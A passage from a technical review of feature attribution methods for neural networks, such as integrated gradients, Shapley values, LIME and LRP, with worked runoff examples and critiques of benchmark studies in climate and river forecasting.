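\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha
$$

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. For the runoff model, the path from a baseline of (0, 0) is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Wetness gets a score of $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$, and rainfall gets $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, which is called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations along the path approximate these integrals.

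*Shapley values* change the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of each change:

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]
$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Starting from (0, 0), changing wetness first has no effect because rainfall is still zero, and changing rainfall then adds 6. If rainfall changes first, wetness adds the 6, so each input adds 3 on average. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ sets of inputs, which is infeasible for a year of daily weather. SHAP methods therefore usually estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

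For its linear fit to altered copies of the input, LIME chooses the scores $\phi_i$ and a constant $\phi_0$ to minimise

$$
\sum_z \pi(z)\Big[f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big]^2
$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the copy $x_z$ keeps input $i$ and 0 if it replaces it with the baseline value, and $\pi(z)$ sets how much each copy counts. With equal weights and a baseline of (0, 0), the runoff model's four copies have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 6. The scores are (3, 3) and the constant is −1.5, so the fitted model gives 4.5 for the actual input instead of 6. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP methods, runs the same regression with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. If LIME instead makes small random changes to the numbers around (2, 3), independent and symmetric, its slopes are (3, 2), the same as the gradient.

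### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the runoff model for any baseline, but their scores depend heavily on which baseline the user picks.

| Method | Baseline | Wetness | Rainfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 3 | 2 | Not a share of the output |
| Input times gradient | None stated | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
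| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the scores explain why the model predicts more runoff than it would for dry soil and no rain. Neither input produces any runoff without the other, so they share the 6 equally. With (1, 1), the scores explain why the prediction is 5 higher than for a wetness of 1 and a rainfall of 1, and rainfall gets the larger share because it has risen further. The baseline (0, 3) has the same rain falling on dry soil, so rainfall scores zero and wetness accounts for the whole difference. This last comparison would suit a forecaster who wants to know why this storm caused a flood when an equally heavy one in August did not.

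Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recognition network. River models have no equally natural choice. Zero rainfall means no rain, but 0 °C is not an absence of temperature, and in a snowy catchment it is close to the point where snow starts to melt. If the inputs were standardised before training, an all-zero baseline represents average weather, with average rain every day.

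Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), which could describe evaporation limited by the scarcer of water ($x_1$) and energy ($x_2$). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to water, because water is scarcer all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half, because raising either one alone from zero changes nothing. Both results follow from reasonable rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

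Shapley values can also use a whole distribution of baselines, and this raises the question of what to do about correlated inputs. The *interventional* version fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones. The *conditional* version fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$
v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]
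$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing inputs. Take a model whose output is simply the day's maximum temperature, and suppose that the minimum temperature, also an input, always equals it in standardised units with a mean of zero. On a day when both are 2, the interventional scores are (2, 0) and the conditional scores are (1, 1). The interventional scores are true to the model, but calculating them requires combinations of temperatures that never occur. The conditional scores follow the data instead and stay within realistic weather. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work that found at least four definitions of Shapley values in use for explaining models, and they recommend that every study name the one it computes.

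### Randomising the model

An explanation that stays the same when the model changes completely cannot be explaining that model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests of heatmap methods for image classifiers. One was the experiment with randomly labelled digits, in which many methods still drew the outline of a zero. In the other, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps.

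When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. So did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

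Integrated gradients and input times gradient still showed the shape of a bird in a photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were disrupted, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The formula for integrated gradients explains much of this, because it multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, the difference between an input and its baseline. An input that equals its baseline scores zero in any network, trained or not. In a river model with a baseline of no rain, rainfall on dry days therefore always scores zero. Part of a hydrologically plausible pattern, such as a heatmap that highlights the rainy days before a flood, would appear even with random weights. The signs and relative sizes of the scores on wet days provide the evidence about the model. A researcher could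 check how much of the pattern comes from the input by computing the same heatmap for an untrained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and the maps from trained and random networks looked different. Chaszczewicz concludes that a failed test does not prove a method is insensitive to weights in general, since the network's architecture and the task may together produce sensible-looking maps. This argument weakens the case for banning guided backpropagation everywhere, but when the method fails the test on a user's own model and data, the heatmap still carries little information about what that network learned.

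People can also deliberately build models for which such explanations are misleading.

### Interactions that one score per input cannot show

A single score per input can leave out how the inputs combine. Suppose a logical function has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. Each input's Shapley value is 1/2 for both AND and OR, so the scores don't distinguish the two functions. For XOR, each input's value is 0, even though the output depends on both inputs.

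| Function | Output at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Shapley values at (1, 1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (½, ½) | 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (½, ½) | −1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | (0, 0) | −2 |

AND and OR receive identical scores, although removing one input changes the output of AND but not of OR. The scores therefore can't distinguish a model that predicts a flood only when heavy rain falls on wet soil (AND) from one that predicts a flood after either of two storms (OR). With XOR, both inputs score zero even though changing either one would flip the output.

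The last column gives a second-order score, $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which measures how far the joint effect of the inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. The score is different for each of the three functions. This method requires one score for every pair of inputs, or more than 66,000 for a year of daily values of a single variable.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested many attribution methods on networks trained on tasks built from such logical gates. Each task also included inputs irrelevant to the answer for comparison, because a zero score might not mean the same thing in every method. An input that the logic requires should at least score higher than one it does not require.

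All the methods failed to capture the necessary information in some scenarios. Many gave the irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly from case to case. Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that the order of the scores carried information about the answer in ways that did not match the usual assumption that high scores mark important inputs. Second-order scores helped distinguish the logical relations.

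In their tests, an important input is one that carries information about the right answer, and not every attribution method is designed to measure that. The zeros for XOR are correct relative to (0, 0), because the output is 0 in both cases and there is no difference to divide between the inputs. But few people looking at a heatmap with two blank inputs would guess that the output depends on both.

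### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. *Complete* has the meaning given above, with the average output taking the place of $f(x')$ if the baseline is a distribution. *Linear* means that when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score comes from its own function. For such a model, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the two properties leave only one possible score:

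$$
\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X'_j)\big]
$$

where $X'_j$ is the baseline value of input $j$. The score depends on the function's value at $x_j$ and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope at $x_j$.

Two hypothetical models predict river flow from warmth, which has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. In the first, flow rises by 3 for each unit of warmth and reaches 6. In the second, flow rises to 8 at a warmth of 1, as snow melts, then falls to 6 at a warmth of 2, as more water evaporates. Warmth scores 6 in both, so the score can't show that slightly more warmth would raise the flow in the first model and lower it in the second.

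The theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two such statements about the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of $x$. It assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine either kind of local behaviour with suitable behaviour further away, as neural networks can, and that the baseline does not lie wholly inside the neighbourhood. Then any rule for choosing between the statements from the scores satisfies

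$$
\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}
$$

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of being correct across all models for which one statement is true, and specificity is its lowest probability of being correct across all models for which the other is true. If a rule detects falling flow with a probability of at least 0.9 for every model with falling flow, it is right with a probability of at most 0.1 for some model with rising flow. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both without using the scores, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

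The theorem's guarantee concerns worst-case models, and it does not establish how often training produces them. The problem may be rare for smooth models with a nearby baseline. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, and the gradient does show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods. In the warmth example, one extra run at 2.1 would be enough to answer the question.

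*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different result, about rankings of inputs by overall importance. When inputs are strongly correlated, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that the ranking places every input above or below every other. This is because training the same model design twice on two interchangeable inputs can produce one model that relies more on the first input and another that relies more on the second. A ranking faithful to both models would reverse between them, so it would not be stable under retraining. A stable ranking can avoid misdescribing either model only by leaving the pair unranked. A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean.

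In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This average is useful to a hydrologist who wants to know what the data support, but it no longer describes any one of the models. The theorem also does not invalidate the scores for a single model, which Caraker and colleagues say SHAP computes correctly. They are wrong to summarise the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, because integrated gradients has both properties.

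### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods contradict each other in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most of them accepted different numbers, since methods use different scales, but expected the methods to agree on the top inputs, their order and their signs.

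Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models for four datasets. One model was an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic. For each sentence, they ranked the 11 words with the largest scores from each method, about a quarter of the average sentence length, and counted how many words held the same position in two methods' rankings. For most pairs of methods, the share was below 0.1, or about one word in 11. This measure is strict, since swapping first and second place counts as two mismatches. Regardless of position, gradient and input times gradient shared 61 percent of their top words, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

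The methods' top five inputs overlapped more on a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, but it has only seven inputs, so two random choices of five would share 71 percent on average. Which methods agreed is more informative. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and input times gradient consistently agreed with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

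Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement of this kind comes from what the methods measure, and much less from differences in quality. They generated data from

$$
Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $X_2$ averages 2, and trained a network to predict $Y$. Consider a case in which $X_2$ is exactly 2, and suppose the network has learned the formula perfectly. The gradient for $X_2$ is 1, because raising it by one unit raises the output by one. Input times gradient is 2, its contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients from an average baseline gives 0, since $X_2$ is no higher than usual. All three numbers are correct, and they would put $X_2$ in quite different places in a ranking.

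Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on the data about defendants and found that most methods other than plain gradients gave highly correlated scores for each input across cases, but ranked the inputs differently within a case. Their formula shows how this can happen. In a model that adds up separate effects, changing the baseline shifts all of one input's scores by the same amount, which leaves correlations across cases intact but can reorder the inputs within a case. In the runoff model, where the inputs interact, changing the baseline does more than shift the scores.

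Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, also conclude that families of methods answer different questions, after comparing them on a chaotic system with known equations. The argument is convincing when someone can state the questions, as for $X_2$. It explains the split that Krishna and colleagues found between two groups of gradient methods, since one group measures sensitivity and the other measures contributions. It is harder to apply to LIME and KernelSHAP, because both mask inputs and fit a linear model. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.90 on images, but on the news sentences KernelSHAP agreed with the other methods noticeably less than LIME did. This may be because the two weight the altered copies differently, but few users could explain how those weights change the question. In a further study by Krishna and colleagues, most participants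 either settled disagreements by a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Stating the baseline makes a score precise, but readers may still misinterpret it. In the runoff model with a baseline of (0, 0), rainfall scores 3 out of 6. Removing the rain would lower the prediction by 6 units, although someone looking at a heatmap would naturally expect a drop of 3. The model predicts no runoff from wet soil without rain or from rain on dry soil.

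## Attribution methods tested on data with known answers

Anyone can work out the correct scores for the two-input runoff model by hand, but not for a trained network, because nobody knows exactly what function it has learned. Several groups have therefore generated training data from their own formula. They can then calculate how much each input contributed to each output and compare explanations of the trained network with that answer.

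The weakness of these tests is that a network may predict the data well without using the formula behind them. A heatmap that disagrees with the formula may therefore still show correctly what the network uses.

### A climate made of separate effects

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea surface temperature. Each map gave the departure from the seasonal average at 458 grid points, and the correlations between places matched real observations. A formula then turned each map into one number, which stood for the climate of some region:

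$$
F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i), \qquad C_i(0) = 0
$$

Each function $C_i$ consists of six straight segments with random slopes, and neighbouring points have similar functions. Because the effects are additive, the contribution of point $i$, relative to a map of zeros, is $C_i(x_i)$.

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. The network explained just over 99 percent of the variance in the output for the remaining maps, while linear regression explained 65 percent. They then correlated each heatmap with the map of true contributions.

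| Model | Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Gradient, SmoothGrad | About 0 |
| Network | Input times gradient, basic LRP rule | About 0.8 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | About 0.8 |
| Network | Occlusion (set one input to zero, record the change in output) | About 0.8 |
| Linear regression | Input times gradient | About 0.55 |

Gradients measure the slope of $C_i$ at $x_i$, while the test compares attributions with the value of $C_i$, so their result doesn't mean that they failed. A variant of LRP that passes back only positive contributions did have a defect. It gave every input the same sign as the prediction, including parts of the ocean that had pushed the output in the opposite direction.

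Mamalakis and colleagues used so many maps because they considered the comparison fair only if the network matched the formula very closely. They expected some mismatch to remain, and the formula itself shows where it came from. If the network had learned $F$ exactly, occlusion would give

$$
F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = C_i(x_i)
$$

and its correlation with the truth would be 1. The same holds for integrated gradients, apart from numerical error. Their scores of 0.8 therefore fall short because of what the network had learned, not because these methods misreported it. Linear regression is an even clearer case. Input times gradient describes exactly how a linear model uses each input, yet it scored only 0.55, because the model was wrong.

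A network can predict well with the wrong contributions when its inputs are correlated. Suppose the output equals the temperature at one grid point, but the network averages the temperatures at that point and a neighbouring one, which have a correlation of 0.98. The network would still explain 99 percent of the variance in the output, although half the weight in its prediction would be on a point with no effect on it.

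### Circles, squares and shifted inputs

In a follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) turned to convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns. Each image contained circular and square frames, and the network had to decide which kind covered more pixels. It was right for slightly more than 99 percent of the test images. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square frame should count towards the answer "squares" and every pixel of a circular frame against it.

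The best method was a composite form of LRP, which uses the basic rule in some layers and the positive-only rule in others. In the example images, its maps correlated with the expected answer at 0.8 to 0.9. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) reached 0.5 to 0.6, and the positive-only rule reached 0.1 to 0.2. The ranking was similar over many images. Mamalakis and colleagues blame the noisier maps partly on *gradient shattering*, the tendency of gradients in deeper networks to vary almost randomly from one pixel to the next.

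This answer is less secure than the one in the climate problem. Whether a pixel counts for or against "squares" depends on the shape around it, so the pixels have no separate effects, and giving each pixel in a frame an equal share is a convention. A network that recognised squares mainly by their corners might classify the images well, and a faithful map would then highlight corners. The test also favours smooth heatmaps, because the expected map is uniform within each frame. Mamalakis and colleagues again argue from the network's accuracy that most of the mismatch comes from the explanations, but accuracy in choosing between two classes is weak evidence of how the network weighs individual pixels.

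A second experiment avoids this problem because it compares a network with itself. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. The frames now had a value of 0 and the background −1. Gradients and Deep SHAP produced much the same maps as before, but input times gradient and most forms of LRP scored the body of each frame as zero. Integrated gradients did too, because its baseline was still zero. Moving the baseline to −1 would have restored the original scores. Converting a river model's temperatures from kelvin to Celsius could alter its heatmaps in the same way.

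Mamalakis and colleagues also applied attribution methods to a network that counted atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air, in simulated weather. Experts had outlined these bands, but the researchers did not treat the outlines as the right answer because the network might have used information from outside them. The attribution maps from several gradient-based methods were too noisy to interpret.

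### One prediction, four baselines

The same group examined the choice of baseline in *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). A network received a map of one year's temperatures from one of 80 climate simulations and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all 80. The average removes most natural variation, such as El Niño, and leaves the warming trend. For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C.

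| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the main scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

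Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. The correct attributions were not known in this study, and Mamalakis and colleagues treat the four maps as answers to four different questions.

They read too much into the first map, though, when they say the network had learned that heat stored at low latitudes keeps the Earth above 0 °C. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, and warm regions are far from 0 °C. It would also give the tropics large scores if the network simply averaged the temperatures on the map.

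### Finding the time but not the variable

River models take in many variables over many days, so a heatmap must identify both the right day and the right variable. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether heatmaps do this for LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks. Each example had 50 variables over 50 time steps, filled with random noise or artificial time series. They added 1 to a chosen block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, and the network had to identify the class. They reported results for networks with accuracy above 95 percent.

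The scores were generally high at the informative times, but at those times they tended to be high for almost every variable, including those without any signal. The type of network made more difference than the method of explanation. For LSTMs, masking the highest-scoring cells was not clearly more damaging than masking random cells. The maps were much better when an image network processed the same data as a picture, or when the series had only one variable. Ismail and colleagues could not explain the cause mathematically. If river models behave similarly, a heatmap could correctly mark 3 May as important but be wrong about whether rain or temperature was the reason.

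One remedy is to mask each time step and measure how much the whole heatmap changes, then do the same for each variable at the important time steps. The two results are multiplied to give the new scores. With gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another.

Ismail and colleagues recognised that a network need not use every informative cell, so they masked the high-scoring cells and measured the loss of accuracy. They filled the gaps with new values from the same random process so that the inputs still resembled the training data. This is a better safeguard than high accuracy alone, because their data were extremely redundant. The larger blocks covered more than 35 percent of the 2,500 cells, but with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of the sum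 of just three informative cells identifies the class 95.8 percent of the time. A network could therefore pass the accuracy threshold without using hundreds of informative cells, and a faithful heatmap would leave those cells blank.

A heatmap may therefore miss some informative cells because the network does not use them. The network is less likely to be the cause when a heatmap highlights cells without any signal, although a badly trained network might respond to those cells.

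A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the study in 2020, objected that most of the datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time, so the failure might be due more to the data than to the methods. The published version uses seven random processes for the background, including some in which each value depends on earlier ones. But the signal is still an artificial block, unlike snow that accumulates for months before it melts.

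### Ranking methods without a known answer

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, doubt that a benchmark can supply the true explanation of a network, since the labels only approximate what the network uses. They instead measured five properties of explanations for two networks that identified the decade of a simulated temperature map:

- robustness, or stability under small changes to the input
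- faithfulness, tested by masking grid points
- concentration of the scores on few points
- overlap with a region that experts expect to matter
- sensitivity to randomising the network or explaining a different class

They converted each measure $q$ to a skill score

$$
S = \frac{q - q_{\text{random}}}{q_{\text{perfect}} - q_{\text{random}}}
$$

so that a random heatmap scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For the fully connected network, integrated gradients, input times gradient and the basic LRP rule were the most faithful, with skill of up to about 0.6. Gradients reacted more strongly when the network was randomised. The faithfulness test again favours methods that measure contributions, so part of their lead was built in.

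On the convolutional network, composite LRP did worse on faithfulness than the other leading attribution methods, although it had done best on circles and squares. The tasks differ, but the result fits the suspicion that the earlier test gave higher scores for smoothness.

All the methods scored poorly on overlap with the North Atlantic, where the simulations contain a patch of cooling. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have chosen the region badly or that the network may not have learned to use it. Testing against expert expectation therefore has the same ambiguity as testing against a known formula, because a low score may reflect what the network learned rather than a fault in the method. They recommend choosing a method by the properties that matter for the task, but only faithfulness and the randomisation tests bear directly on whether a heatmap describes the network, so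 a stable, concise heatmap can still be wrong.

### References derived from the Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues built a separate reference for each family of methods. They used Lorenz-63, a simplified model of a fluid heated from below, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{x} &= 10\,(y - x)\\
\dot{y} &= 28x - y - xz\\
\dot{z} &= xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z
\end{aligned}
$$

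A dot marks a rate of change over time, and the constants are the ones Lorenz used. The state $(x, y, z)$ circles within one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Near the crossing, a tiny change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe the state enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

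To find the true response, they followed a very small change $\delta$ in the starting state. It evolves according to

$$
\dot{\delta} = \begin{pmatrix} -10 & 10 & 0\\ 28 - z & -1 & -x\\ y & x & -\tfrac{8}{3} \end{pmatrix}\delta
$$

Solving this along the path for 0.25 time units gives a matrix $J$, whose entry $J_{oi}$ is the effect of a small change in input $i$ on output $o$. This linear calculation, which weather forecasters call a tangent-linear model, uses the Lorenz equations and not the network. Higgs and colleagues then put $J$ in place of a network's gradient in the explanation methods' formulas.

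| Family | Methods | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | $J_{oi}(x)$ |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input times gradient, LRP | $x_i\,J_{oi}(x)$ |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 J_{oi}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$ |

In the table, $x$ is the whole state, $x_i$ is one of its three entries, and $x'$ is the baseline, here the average state.

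The comparison at 500 states used all nine scores from each method, one for every pair of input and output. The methods grouped into the three families, and each family grouped with its own reference. Input times gradient correlated at 0.95 with two forms of LRP, but at only 0.68 with the positive-only form. Correlations between the gradient and the methods with a built-in baseline ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. Ignoring the signs of the scores raised these correlations to as much as 0.35, so a heatmap that shows only the size of each score hides much of the difference between the families.

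Excluding positive-only LRP, the sizes of the attribution scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference from the wrong family. The signs depended less on the choice of reference, with 90 to 100 percent agreement for the right one and 65 to 76 percent for the wrong one. A benchmark with a single "true" heatmap can therefore score a method as wrong when it correctly measures something else, as happened to gradients in the climate problem.

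Matching the formulas also removes much of the doubt about whether a difference comes from the network or the explanation. A computer can calculate a network's gradient exactly, apart from rounding. If the gradient differs from $J$, the explanation is still faithful to the network, but the network responds differently from the Lorenz system. The same is true of input times gradient, and of integrated gradients with enough steps. LRP's rules can depart from the reference formula, so the explanation may also contribute to the difference. For most of these methods, the comparison therefore tests how physically realistic the network is.

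### Accurate forecasts with the wrong response

Higgs and colleagues next asked where the network's response was most realistic. For each state, they measured how unevenly the system stretches small differences by dividing the largest stretching factor of $J$ by the smallest. This ratio is high in the unstable corridor between the lobes. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch between the explanation and its reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80, while forecast errors rose slightly (0.23). Explanations therefore tended to agree best with the physics in the corridor, where forecasting was hardest, and worst in the stable parts of the lobes, where forecasts were best.

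They suggest that small differences grow little in the stable parts, so a network can have the wrong response there and still forecast well. More generally, accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes. For example, adding the ripple $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1.

Measuring mismatch by the angle between the explanation and the reference may exaggerate the pattern, because the angle does not reflect their overall size. An error of 0.5 at right angles to the reference produces an angle of about 3 degrees if the reference has length 10, and about 27 degrees if it has length 1. In the Lorenz system the product of the three stretching factors is the same everywhere, so a high ratio tends to go with a large $J$. The network's absolute errors could therefore be equal everywhere and still produce larger angles in the stable parts. Comparing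 absolute differences would show how much of the pattern is due to the choice of measure. Whatever the result, an $R^2$ of 0.9999 did not rule out unrealistic responses.

Higgs and colleagues summarise the result by saying that explanations can be least reliable where the AI forecasts best. That is true when the explanations are used as guides to the physics, but they may still describe the network entirely faithfully.

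In the third family, the average state has $x$ and $y$ close to zero. If both are exactly zero, the Lorenz equations keep them there while $z$ decays, so the system never reaches either lobe. The integrated gradients path starts at this average state, and therefore outside the states the network was trained on. The equations still hold there, but the network's response may be arbitrary.

Higgs and colleagues describe Lorenz-63 as a best case because it has only three variables and its equations are known exactly. For the real atmosphere, a physical model could supply only an approximate reference. They also question robustness as a general requirement, since a small change near a tipping point can rightly produce a very different explanation. Bommer and colleagues' robustness score could therefore penalise a correct method in the corridor between the lobes.

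### Six methods on one river

Attribution methods have been compared in river forecasting, but without known answers to check them against. In *Exploring different explainable artificial intelligence algorithms applied to a LSTM*, Ley, Bormann and Casper (2023) applied six methods to a model of the Ems, a lowland river in Germany fed largely by groundwater. Four of the methods use gradients, and two alter the model's inputs. The researchers used them to estimate how many past days mattered for each prediction.

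All six methods gave a similar seasonal pattern, with fewer influential days in the wet spring and more in the dry summer and autumn, but the number of influential days differed between methods. Ley and colleagues concluded that all six were suitable for interpretation, but the agreement supports only the seasonal pattern. Someone who wanted to know whether rain from three months ago affected a forecast could get different answers depending on the method.

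They also found that the number of influential days rose when soil moisture fell, and took this as evidence that the LSTM had recognised soil water as the main driver of the river. This evidence is weak because many quantities in a catchment rise and fall once a year, so two of them can follow opposite seasonal patterns without one explaining the other. A stronger test would be to train an LSTM on flows simulated by a conventional river model. Rerunning that model with altered rain would give the true response for each past day, which could then be compared with Ley and colleagues' six estimates.

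## Removing inputs to measure faithfulness

No formula gives the correct heatmap for a real river such as the Ems, so researchers usually test heatmaps on the model itself. They remove the inputs that a heatmap ranks highest, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. Then they repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen inputs. If the heatmap is faithful, removing its top inputs should change the prediction more than removing random ones. But the result depends heavily on how many inputs researchers remove at once and what they replace them with.

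### Common removal measures

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, introduced two measures that are still widely used. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, such as the probability of the class it predicts, and let $R$ be the set of top-ranked inputs. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input with $R$ removed and $x_R$ for the input with everything except $R$ removed. Then

$$
\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)
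$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the output falls a lot when the top inputs are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the output falls little when only the top inputs are kept. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.9. If that probability falls to 0.3 without the top inputs and to 0.8 with only the top inputs, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1.

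Both values depend on how many inputs count as top-ranked. The *deletion* and *insertion* scores from *RISE* (2018) avoid choosing one number. If $S_k$ holds the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ inputs, they are approximately

$$
\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{S_k})
$$

Deletion starts from the full input and should be low. Insertion starts from a blank one and should be high.

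These measures treat a fall in output as evidence that the explanation is faithful. That works when the output is the probability of a class, but removing a hot, dry week from a river model's input can correctly raise the predicted flow. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that applying such measures to numerical predictions requires specifying which changes count. The simplest choice is to use the size of the change, regardless of direction.

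### Redundant inputs

The earlier model that predicts a flood after either of two storms computes $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and here both inputs equal 1. If removing an input sets it to 0, removing either storm alone leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers the output to 0. A heatmap that marks only the first storm therefore has perfect sufficiency, because that storm alone keeps the output at 1, and zero comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing.

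Adding a third input that the model ignores shows how deletion and insertion respond to redundancy.

| Ranking, highest first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm 1, storm 2, ignored input | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Storm 1, ignored input, storm 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ignored input, storm 1, storm 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

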